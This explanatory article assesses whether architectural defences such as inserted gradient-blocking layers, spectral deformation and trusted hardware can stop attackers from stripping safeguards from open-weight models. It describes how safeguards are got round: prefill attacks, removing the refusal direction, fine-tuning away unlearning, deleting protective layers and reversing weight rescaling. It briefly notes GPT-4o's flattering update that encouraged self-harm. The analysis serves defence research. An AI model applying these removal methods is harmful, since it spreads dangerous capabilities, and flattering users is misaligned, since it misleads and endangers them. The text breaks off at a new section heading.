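# Can architectural changes protect open-weight models from attackers who can edit them?

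## What can an attacker do to a model whose weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include the language models gpt-oss from OpenAI, Llama from Meta and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers usually build in safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. These safeguards are stored in the same files as the rest of the model, so anyone who has the files can edit them. Researchers use "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights, structure or internal activations after release.

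Some researchers have tried to counter tampering by changing the network before release. They insert extra layers or rearrange the weights so that a tampered copy stops working or costs far too much to retrain. Attackers can do a great deal with a downloaded model, and whether this approach can succeed depends on what they can do.

### What the download contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers), then puts the vectors through a long series of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next token. Most of the calculations are multiplications by large tables of numbers, and those numbers are the weights. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 120 billion of them. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow,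 and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model's knowledge and habits end up in the weights, with no separate store of facts or list of rules that a developer could lock.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute in a stack of layers, often several dozen. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If x is the vector that reaches a layer, and f(x) is what the layer computes from it, the next layer receives x + f(x). If someone deletes the layer, the next one receives only x, which is often close enough to its usual input for the model to keep working. A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it runs. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed until someone edits them, activations change with every input.

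Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but it needs only a tiny fraction of the text and computing power, so people without the resources to build a model can still adapt one.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model before release on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, until it declines such requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Unlearning, by contrast, is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers often check whether unlearning worked with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

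### What the attacker can do with it

An attacker's easiest step is to switch off the filters around the model. These are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and companies that run a model on their own servers usually add them. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but it then runs on the user's computer, and the user can simply not start it. That takes no data, no extra computing power and hardly any skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as very valuable to release but trivial to disable.

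An attacker can also manipulate the text that goes into the model. One way is to put a request inside a cover story, which people also try on closed models. With a local copy, the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue from there. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used this method to get harmful answers from all 50 models they tested, from six providers. They describe it as relatively easy to carry out. The attacker needs only enough hardware to run the model.

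An attacker with basic programming skills can also steer the model while it runs, which means changing its behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. Steering can weaken safeguards. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. In many models, this part amounts to a refusal direction in the residual stream, and removing it makes the model refuse much less. An attacker can find this direction with a modest set of example requests and without training the model.

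The attacker can make the same change permanent by editing the weights, and the altered copy then refuses less for everyone who downloads it. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so the attacker has to rent data-centre hardware, but a private person could still afford it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude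 models, partly because outsiders cannot edit Claude's weights.

An attacker can also change the model's structure. The software that runs an open-weight model reads the number and order of its layers from a description that comes with the weights. The user can rewrite that description, so an attacker can delete a layer, add one, or merge two into one. The attacker can also make function-preserving changes, which alter the weights or layers but leave the model's outputs the same. For example, suppose two matrices W₁ and W₂ act on a vector x, one directly after the other. The result, W₂W₁x, stays the same if someone replaces W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. A developer can use such changes to publish the weights in an awkward form, but an attacker can use them to put the weights in a convenient form, or can multiply the two matrices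 together, which removes A. Structural edits need little computing power and no training data, but the attacker must understand how the network fits together and which part to remove.

Fine-tuning requires more: examples of the wanted behaviour and the hardware to train on them, though the amounts can be small. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, a literature review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how fast the knowledge returns. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose score on WMDP-Bio had been reduced by unlearning to 20%, slightly below the score for guessing. After 20 to 120 training steps (each a single update of the weights on a small batch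 of examples), depending on the settings, the model scored between 61% and 67%. Some defences took longer to undo in their tests, but, as Casper and colleagues state, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

The last and most demanding option is distillation, which leaves the released weights unchanged. The attacker asks the model questions and trains a different model on the answers. This requires a large, well-chosen set of questions, considerable experience in training models, and far more computing power than the edits above. Rearranging the original model's layers cannot prevent it, because the new model has its own layers. Distillation cannot pass on knowledge that the released model never includes in its answers.

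Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who can afford to distil the model or train one from scratch. Excluding training from scratch seems fair, since someone with that much money hardly needs the released model. Excluding distillation is harder to accept when a defence promises only to make retraining expensive, because an attacker will compare the cost of breaking the defence with the cost of distilling the model and choose the cheaper option.

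An attacker can also combine these methods. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and chooses the attack accordingly, might delete a protective layer and then fine-tune the model. Defenders cannot rely much on secrecy, because researchers publish their defences and anyone who downloads the model can inspect the altered network.

### Why a release cannot be taken back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies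 already on other people's disks.

Users can decline a patch for an open-weight model. Those who want the safer version will install it, but a user who wants the fault will keep the old files. Filters are also optional. A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model has good reason to keep the filter running to protect pupils, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it can run it without the filter. The developer also loses the other tools of a closed service, such as monitoring for suspicious use or banning accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are released.

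That analysis also describes the benefits of open weights. People can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. These benefits depend on the same freedom to copy and modify that the attacker uses, so honest users would lose a good deal if a defence took that freedom away from everyone.

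The more capable the model, the more harm an attacker could do with it. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### How common modified models are

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them, because somebody else has already posted one. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed the safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. The count is rough because uploaders choose the tags themselves and several entries may derive from one original model. It shows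 that removing safeguards has become routine, but not how many people use these models or for what.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model that merely no longer refuses requests, and enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The people he interviewed disagree about how much this matters. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, regards them as censorship and says that removing them just gives the user a model that answers. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University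 of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but sees a difference between that and handing the result to everybody. His point matters for the defences because only the first attacker needs the skill and money to carry out the attack, while everyone after that needs only a download and the hardware to run it.

Stripped models are also on sale. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and on 31 August a start-up launched a commercial version without the built-in refusals, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The seller advertises it for offensive security work and says it keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability. The same report notes that the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release safety checks does not cover open models. By October, CBS News had explained the subject to a general audience in *Open-weight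 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, which also reported researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from image models. Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

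### Accidents and attackers

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. Training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the hospital that fine-tunes a model for its discharge letters may end up with one that answers questions the original would have declined. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this problem from deliberate attack. Their "safety regime" has no adversary, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards sturdier in ordinary use. Their "security regime" has motivated attackers with varying skill and money.

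A defence can be useful in the safety regime and still fail in the security regime. If it makes ordinary fine-tuning less likely to erase refusals, it helps the hospital, whose staff have no reason to look for a way round it, but an attacker will look for one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that their own method slows ordinary retraining but fails against an attacker who knows enough about it. Many disputes over whether a defence "works" come from testing it in the safety regime and advertising it for the security regime.

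If enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, the most a developer can hope for in the security regime is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough, as Casper and colleagues argue. How burdensome it must be depends on the threat model, which is a description of the attacker's abilities, knowledge, resources and goals, and of what counts as a successful defence. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". They considered filtering dangerous topics out of the training data more promising than unlearning or suppressing concepts in a finished model, both of which a skilled person can often reverse by fine-tuning.

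The same objection applies more strongly to architectural defences. Their designers typically assume that the attacker has full access to the weights, as anyone publishing those weights must. That access includes the protective layer, the awkwardly scaled matrix and the description of how the software should connect them, so the defence cannot rely on the attacker leaving any of these in place.

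## Can an inserted protective layer survive if the attacker can delete it?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, designed a pair of layers that a developer can add to a finished language model before release. The pair is meant to stop anyone from fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, without changing its answers or preventing harmless fine-tuning. In their experiments, the model's refusals survived every harmful fine-tuning run. But they assume the attacker will leave the pair in place.

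### How the added layers block learning

Fine-tuning depends on the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the shift that would improve the model's prediction. The training software computes it from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it uses the gradient at the layer's output to calculate how to adjust the layer's weights, then computes the gradient at the layer's input, which it uses for the layer below. If the gradient at a layer's input is zero for some example, that example contributes nothing to the weight updates in any of the layers below.

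The first of the two added layers, the cubic layer, sits directly after the last transformer layer. For each token, it receives a row vector h and computes a single number, s = hWhᵀ, where W is a square matrix that the developer has fixed in advance. It then outputs y = sh, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. If G is the gradient at the layer's output, the gradient at its input is 2(G·h)hW + sG. Both terms vanish when hW = 0, so the developer needs a W that makes hW zero for harmful examples and nonzero for harmless ones.

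To find the matrix W, the developer runs a collection of harmful questions and answers through the model, records each vector h that reaches the cubic layer, and looks for directions at right angles to all of them. These directions form the null space. If the columns of a matrix V span it, then W = VVᵀ gives hW = 0 for every recorded vector.

The rest of the network needs h, not sh, so a second layer, the "Inverse Adapter", undoes the scaling. Because yWyᵀ equals s³, dividing y by the cube root of yWyᵀ gives back h. Suppose the vectors have only three components, and the third is zero in every harmful example. W then picks out the third component, and s is that component squared. For the harmless vector (1, 2, 0.5), s is 0.25 and the cubic layer outputs (0.25, 0.5, 0.125). The adapter squares 0.125, takes the cube root to get 0.25, and divides the output by 0.25 to restore (1, 2, 0.5). For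 the harmful vector (1, 2, 0), s is zero and the cubic layer outputs (0, 0, 0), from which no adapter can recover the original vector.

Exact blocking and unchanged outputs are therefore incompatible. Each new harmful example also leaves the exact method fewer directions at right angles to all the examples. For one of the test collections, the null space disappeared after 13 or 14 examples. Huang and colleagues instead use directions in which the harmful vectors are very small rather than zero, and add an explicit rule they call a backward gate. The gate computes r = ‖hW‖/‖h‖, roughly the share of the vector h that lies in the chosen directions. If r is at or below a threshold, the gate sets the gradient to zero.

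The gate does all of the blocking. Without it, the cubic layer and the adapter would have no effect on training, because together they turn h back into h, and a function that returns its input also passes gradients back unchanged. By the chain rule, the adapter cancels whatever the cubic layer does to the gradient, apart from rounding errors.

### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They built a protected version of each model for each of three collections of harmful requests: JailbreakBench, HarmBench (which they call HarmfulBench) and the unsafe part of BeaverTails. They then attacked these versions by fine-tuning the last five transformer layers on harmful examples, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. For comparison, they ran the same attack on the unprotected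 models and on three training-based defences, including Antibody.

| Model | Collection | Success rate before the attack | After, no defence | After, Antibody | After, with the gate | Harmless examples that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
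| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

With the gate, the success rate after the attack equals the rate before it in all six cases. This follows almost automatically from the set-up. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the developer had used to choose W. The developer also set the threshold at the highest r among the harmful reference examples, so the gate blocked all of them and the five layers received no gradient. The result confirms that the gate closes when it should, but gives little information about an attacker who trains on different examples.

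There is some evidence that the gate would catch a few of those too. Harmful BeaverTails examples that weren't used to choose W still tended to have a lower r than harmless ones. But the two groups overlap, and a gate that blocked every harmful reference example also blocked 21% of the harmless ones in Qwen and 31% in Llama. If someone fine-tunes Llama on innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, the model could learn nothing from almost a third of the data. A larger reference collection makes the overlap worse. When the developer built the gate for Qwen from about 200 BeaverTails examples and set it to block 95% of them, all the harmless test examples passed. With 500 examples, only a little over 60% did.

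### Attacks that the assumptions allow

Huang and colleagues call their setting "provider-controlled partially protected open-weight" release, or PPOW. Most of the weights are open, and the developer somehow protects a small part that matters for safety. The attacker knows the architecture and controls the training of the open weights, including the data, the software and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The attacker has about 100 harmful examples and one data-centre processor. Huang and colleagues exclude any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected part.

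The defence can fail even within these limits. In one appendix, Huang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and trained the protected Qwen model on harmless data that differed from the data used to set it. The gate kept blocking every harmful example when the updates were small, but with the largest updates they tried, it soon blocked none, because training had changed the model's vectors but not W. An attacker who can choose the data and the optimiser could train on harmless data in this way before training on the harmful examples.

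The gate also does not affect the training of anything after it, because gradients travel backwards. In the tested models, the final matrix that turns vectors into token probabilities comes after the pair. The experiments did not train that matrix, so it is unclear how much an attacker could achieve by training it alone.

A more basic problem is that a file of weights contains numbers, and the attacker's own software computes the gradients from them. The gate is an instruction to that software to discard some of the gradients, and an attacker can ignore it. Huang and colleagues reject several rival defences for depending on a particular training procedure when an attacker can pick another. The same objection applies to their gate. They could reply that ignoring the gate counts as bypassing the protected part, which they exclude, but then the attacker doesn't really control the training software.

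The defence does not stop attacks that need no gradients. The pair does not change the model's ordinary computation, so an attacker can still write the beginning of the answer or remove the refusal direction, as in the original model.

### What deletion restores

Huang and colleagues checked that their pair leaves ordinary outputs unchanged. On 2,000 general questions, Qwen scored 66% and Llama 60%, both with and without the added layers. On another 500 harmless inputs, they compared the original model's outputs with those computed from the vectors the adapter recovered. The most likely next token was the same every time, and the vectors differed by less than 0.3%.

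This benefits ordinary users, but it also means an attacker who deletes both layers gets the original model back. That model still refuses harmful requests at first, but it is also still vulnerable to fine-tuning, as the "no defence" column of the table shows. Deleting the layers requires no harmful examples or training, so it takes less work than the attack that Huang and colleagues tested.

They exclude deletion, arguing that it requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning in the PPOW setting. But that is true only because they define PPOW as a release in which the protected part "cannot be removed at negligible cost". Something else has to make removal difficult, and they suggest freezing the part, encrypting it, entangling it with the rest of the network, or fusing it with neighbouring computation. Freezing only marks weights as not to be trained, which doesn't prevent deletion.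 The experiments test none of the other measures, so they cannot show that a released model would be safe.

### When the model needs the protective part

The difficulty extends to any protective part that a developer publishes along with the rest of the network. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker can run the network without the part, or with something else in its place.
2. If the answers the attacker wants are just as good without the part, deleting it costs nothing.
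3. If those answers get worse, the attacker can fit a replacement, and the protection is worth at most what the replacement costs.
4. The part therefore protects the model only as far as a replacement is expensive.

The first step is true of any model whose weights and structure are fully public. The second depends on deleting the right part, which here is the cubic layer together with its adapter. If the attacker removed only the cubic layer from the middle of a network, the adapter would still rescale its input, and the later layers would receive vectors of the wrong length. The second step also concerns the answers that the attacker wants, which may differ from those that most users want. Deleting a part that acts only on dangerous requests changes the model's behaviour, but in a way the attacker wants. Deletion is a real loss to the attacker only if the part contributes a lot to abilities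 the attacker needs, since many attackers will accept a slightly worse model.

A developer can design a protective layer so that deleting it alone changes the model's outputs. SpecDef, the method of Rosati and colleagues, does this by adding layers that compensate for changes to other weights. Whether the protection survives then depends on whether the attacker can train a substitute. If the model is fully public, the attacker can feed any input into the protective part and record the output, which provides unlimited training examples. The training can still take considerable compute. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) estimates that refitting the modules its method replaces takes as much as about 50 ordinary fine-tuning runs. An attacker who wants the model for one task would not do this, though one who plans to share the result might.

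Huang and colleagues' main suggestion for making their own pair hard to remove is to train a single block to replace both the Inverse Adapter and the transformer layer that follows it. If the attacker deletes the cubic layer, this fused block receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, and the model's answers should get worse. They present this as a preliminary idea, trained on little data, and give no figures for how well the fused block works or how hard the fusion is to undo. The idea also doesn't fit the version they tested, in which the pair comes after the last transformer layer and has no following layer to fuse with.

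Fusion would also leave the gate unprotected, so an attacker could keep the cubic layer and the fused block and train without the gate. The gradients should be usable as long as the cubic layer and fused block together closely reproduce the original computation. The attacker could instead remove the fused block, and would then need to replace only one layer. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the original layer is already public. For a new model, the attacker would have to train a substitute, a task much like the developer's in making the fused block.

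### Locking the weights inside hardware

The PPOW assumption would be true if the attacker never received the protected part in readable form. Encrypting the file is not enough, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before using them, and the attacker owns the computer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), it is often too slow for language models.

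The more practical choice is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that even the computer's operating system cannot read. The chip can send the developer a signed proof that it is genuine and running approved code, which is called attestation. The developer then sends it the key to decrypt the weights, which are readable only inside the environment. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likens this to digital rights management, which lets customers play a film but not copy it.

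On ordinary devices these environments are slow and have little memory. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes fitting a whole language model inside one as often infeasible. Many designs therefore keep only light calculations inside, and disguise the large matrix multiplications before sending them to an ordinary graphics processor. To multiply an input X by a secret matrix M, the trusted part sends out a masked version of M, the graphics processor multiplies X by that, and the trusted part removes the effect of the mask from the result. A completely random mask would hide M well, but removing its effect would take as much work as multiplying X by M. Designers therefore use masks whose effects take less work to remove, such as shuffling the columns of M, rescaling them or adding a simple pattern.

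Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to several published schemes of this kind. The lightweight masks preserve much of the direction of the original columns, so an attacker can compare the masked columns with those of the public model from which the secret one was fine-tuned. With this comparison and a little extra training, the researchers closely copied four protected models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. They also proposed stronger masks, but tested them only against their existing attack and do not claim the masks are secure in general. A developer could prevent this comparison by training a new model from scratch and keeping every version secret.

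Some data-centre processors can protect the whole calculation and so avoid the split, but Zhou and colleagues leave them out of their study. An attacker who owns the machine can also look for side channels, such as a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing, that give clues about the secret numbers. *Tessera* (2026), a design for sending encrypted weights to a chip in the user's device, excludes power and electromagnetic measurements from its threat model. This is a serious omission for a model that anyone can take home, because the attacker can measure the device for months.

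A device can also check that nobody has altered its model. In *AttestLLM* (2025), the trusted environment looks for hidden marks in randomly chosen layers and halts the model if they are missing. A model with four altered layers had about a 0.35% chance of passing ten rounds of checks. These checks help a manufacturer control what runs on its own devices, but they cannot stop someone who has a readable copy of the weights from running it on another machine.

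Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand the most capable attackers, such as states. Even the best installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. It would have no operating system and could not run general-purpose programs. The hardware would limit outside access to sending inputs and receiving answers, with perhaps a few other functions.

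Nobody has built such a module for a large model, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to take several more years. AI chips give off a lot of heat and need fast connections to one another, and both the heat and the connections have to pass through the sealed casing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reported that the techniques had still not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because it has to give out answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem.

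### Which part to lock away

Secure hardware would not stop an attacker from bypassing the pair of layers in *Gradient Immunity*. A sealed chip that held only those two layers would return every vector unchanged, so the attacker could run the model without it. To protect the model, the chip has to hold something that the model needs and that an attacker cannot easily replace.

Another team measured how easily an attacker can replace missing layers. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) hid some layers of the language model Llama2-70B and gave the attacker the rest. The attacker filled the gap with randomly initialized layers and trained the model on about 51,000 examples to imitate the original. With only the last transformer layer hidden, the copy regained about 78% of the original's performance on average. With a few layers at the start of the network hidden, less than 3% of the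 parameters, it regained about 22%, no better than when the whole model was hidden. An error in an early layer disturbs every layer after it, so a replacement there has to be much more accurate. An attacker with far more examples might do better. The published version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers five models and also finds that hiding early layers protects a model better than hiding late ones.

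Any defence that uses a gate to block gradients prevents learning only in the layers before the gate, so the gate has to sit near the end of the network to cover most of them. But an attacker can most easily replace a hidden part at the end. A hidden part at the start is hard to replace, but a gate there leaves nearly every layer trainable.

Hanbo Huang's team designed their scheme to prevent theft, and it does little against misuse. Users can fine-tune the exposed layers and get results within 4% of fully fine-tuning an open model, which the team counts as a success. An attacker can fine-tune those layers too, and does not need to copy the hidden ones as long as the device keeps running them. To prevent harmful fine-tuning, the hardware would have to control training as well as storage, and somebody would have to decide what each user may train.

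### Keeping a part on the developer's server

A developer could also hold back a few layers and run them on its own server. Users would then need that server for every answer, so the developer would keep the controls of a closed service. Users could replace the missing layers as easily as layers hidden in hardware, because they see the layers' inputs and outputs, but the developer could at least notice someone sending tens of thousands of queries.

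Users would have to send their text, or vectors computed from it, to the server. Hanbo Huang and colleagues point out that these exchanges can leak private information, and that fine-tuning such a split model still requires users to upload data. Cryptography and trusted hardware can reduce the privacy risk. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a system in which the provider keeps all the weights, while the steps that need no weights run in an isolated virtual machine that keeps the user's questions and answers confidential. But that system protects customers of a closed model, who still lose access if the provider withdraws it.

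### What users would lose

Keeping part of the model on a server would take away some of the privacy and control that open weights give users. It could also slow the model down, since *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists faster responses among the advantages of running a model locally. A sealed module could keep the data in the building, but if it allowed only inference (running a finished model), the hospital could not fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. Locking only some layers restricts fine-tuning less. Hanbo Huang and colleagues hid layers of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned the rest for mathematics. The model scored 29% with one layer hidden and 21% with five.

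Outsiders would also find it harder to examine the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models, including closed ones, came from studying open weights. If the locked part is the safeguard itself, independent researchers cannot test it as thoroughly as the layers in *Gradient Immunity*, whose flaws are visible because their design is public.

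The losses would fall most heavily on people with the fewest alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad. Gomes still favours hardware controls, with chips that attest to what they are running, because he thinks restricting access alone would push users towards unsupervised channels. He acknowledges that older hardware, the huge scale of attestation and civil liberties concerns make the transition difficult. Older hardware is a particular problem for open-weight models because a machine without the new chips needs the weights in readable form to run a model, and its owner can then copy and edit them.

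## Can the weights be made too unstable to retrain?

The gate in *Gradient Immunity* works only if the attacker's software discards gradients. Another kind of defence lets the software compute every gradient correctly, but arranges the weights so that applying them wrecks the model.

Such defences rely on function-preserving changes. For example, suppose a tiny network has two weights, 2 and 3, with a ReLU between them, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input 1, the network computes 1 × 2 = 2, the ReLU leaves that at 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. Dividing the first weight by 1,000 and multiplying the second by 1,000 gives weights of 0.002 and 3,000, but the output is still 6, and it stays the same for every other input too. However, the rescaled network is much more sensitive to changes in its first weight. Adding 0.001 to that weight changes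 the output from 6 to 9, while the same addition in the original network changes it from 6 to 6.003.

Training consists of many such small changes. In the simplest method, each weight changes by its gradient times the learning rate, a number that the person training the model chooses. Suppose an attacker wants an output of 7, measures the error as the squared difference from 7, and trains only the first weight with a learning rate of 0.01. In the original network, the first step raises the output from 6 to 6.18. In the rescaled network, it raises the output to about 180,000. The attacker could avoid this with a learning rate below about one ten-millionth. That would work in a network with two weights, because changing the first one is enough to reach 7. But a language model has billions of weights, and a learning rate that is safe for the most sensitive ones may be too small to train the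 others.

### Why an attacker can rescale the weights back

The attacker can repair the small network without knowing that the developer used a factor of 1,000. The two weights multiply to 6, so the attacker can replace each with the square root of 6, about 2.45. The output stays the same, and neither weight is unusually sensitive any more. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* points out that in a real network, the attacker can compare the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers and even out any imbalance.

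An attacker can also remove an inserted invertible matrix A by multiplying its two neighbours together, for example the value and output matrices in a transformer's attention layers. If the attacker wants two matrices again, to keep the model's usual structure, they can split the product using a singular value decomposition. This breaks any matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along each axis (the singular values), and another rotation. The attacker gives each new matrix the square root of every stretch. The new matrices depend only on the product, so they are the same whichever A the developer chose.

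Known ways to change the weights without changing the model's function follow a few simple patterns, mainly rescaling, reordering and multiplying by invertible matrices. According to the same paper, an informed attacker can detect and reverse all of these with negligible effort.

### How SpecDef makes training unstable

SpecDef, short for "spectral deformation", is the most thoroughly studied defence of this kind. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented it as a way to make a model too slow and unstable to learn any new task. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published a version that follows an exact formula and a proof showing how an attacker can undo it.

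The method raises the curvature of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. When it is high, the gradient is accurate only very close to the current weights, so a large step overshoots. If L is the highest curvature in any direction, ordinary gradient descent makes steady progress with a learning rate of 1/L and can diverge above 2/L, with each step overshooting by more than the last. In the two-weight example, rescaling raises the curvature for the first weight from 18 to 18 million, which lowers its highest stable learning rate from about 0.1 to about 0.0000001.

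Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to lengthen training. A developer could try to trap the model in a bad solution that training cannot leave, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any solution the attacker wants, but a capable model is already close to good solutions for most new tasks. The remaining option is to increase curvature. For a broad class of losses, the number of steps that guarantees a given result grows with the square of L. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best possible gradient method, it grows with the square root of L. If L rises a hundredfold, the number of steps rises 10,000-fold in the first case and tenfold in the second. These step counts are sufficient, but a particular training run may need fewer, so only experiments can show how much fine-tuning slows down in practice.

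A developer can raise L by changing a single weight matrix. Rosati and colleagues prove this by looking at blocks of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. Some blocks have the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix and A and C come from the calculations around it. The highest curvature is then at least

σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C. The two cosines measure how closely the directions that the matrices stretch line up. If the developer multiplies σ₁(B) by 1,000 and the other factors stay the same, this lower limit on the curvature also rises 1,000-fold. If the directions in either pair are perpendicular, their cosine is zero and so is the lower limit. In networks small enough for researchers to compute the curvature exactly, raising σ₁(B) from 1 to 1,000 raised the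 highest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

SpecDef inflates the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adds a compensating layer after each one. Suppose a matrix stretches vectors by 2 in one direction and by 1 in another. With a multiplier of 1,000, the published matrix stretches them by 2,000 and 1. The compensating layer then shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the second unchanged, so the two layers together give the original stretches. If the original matrix is UΣVᵀ and Σ̃ contains the inflated singular values, the developer publishes UΣ̃Vᵀ followed by UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ.

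The developer chooses the multiplier by finding the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns. If that rate is one millionth, a multiplier of about a million should leave the attacker with no usable rate, because higher rates make the model diverge and lower ones have almost no effect. In most of the language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Applying the method to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point.

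### What happened when researchers retrained the protected models

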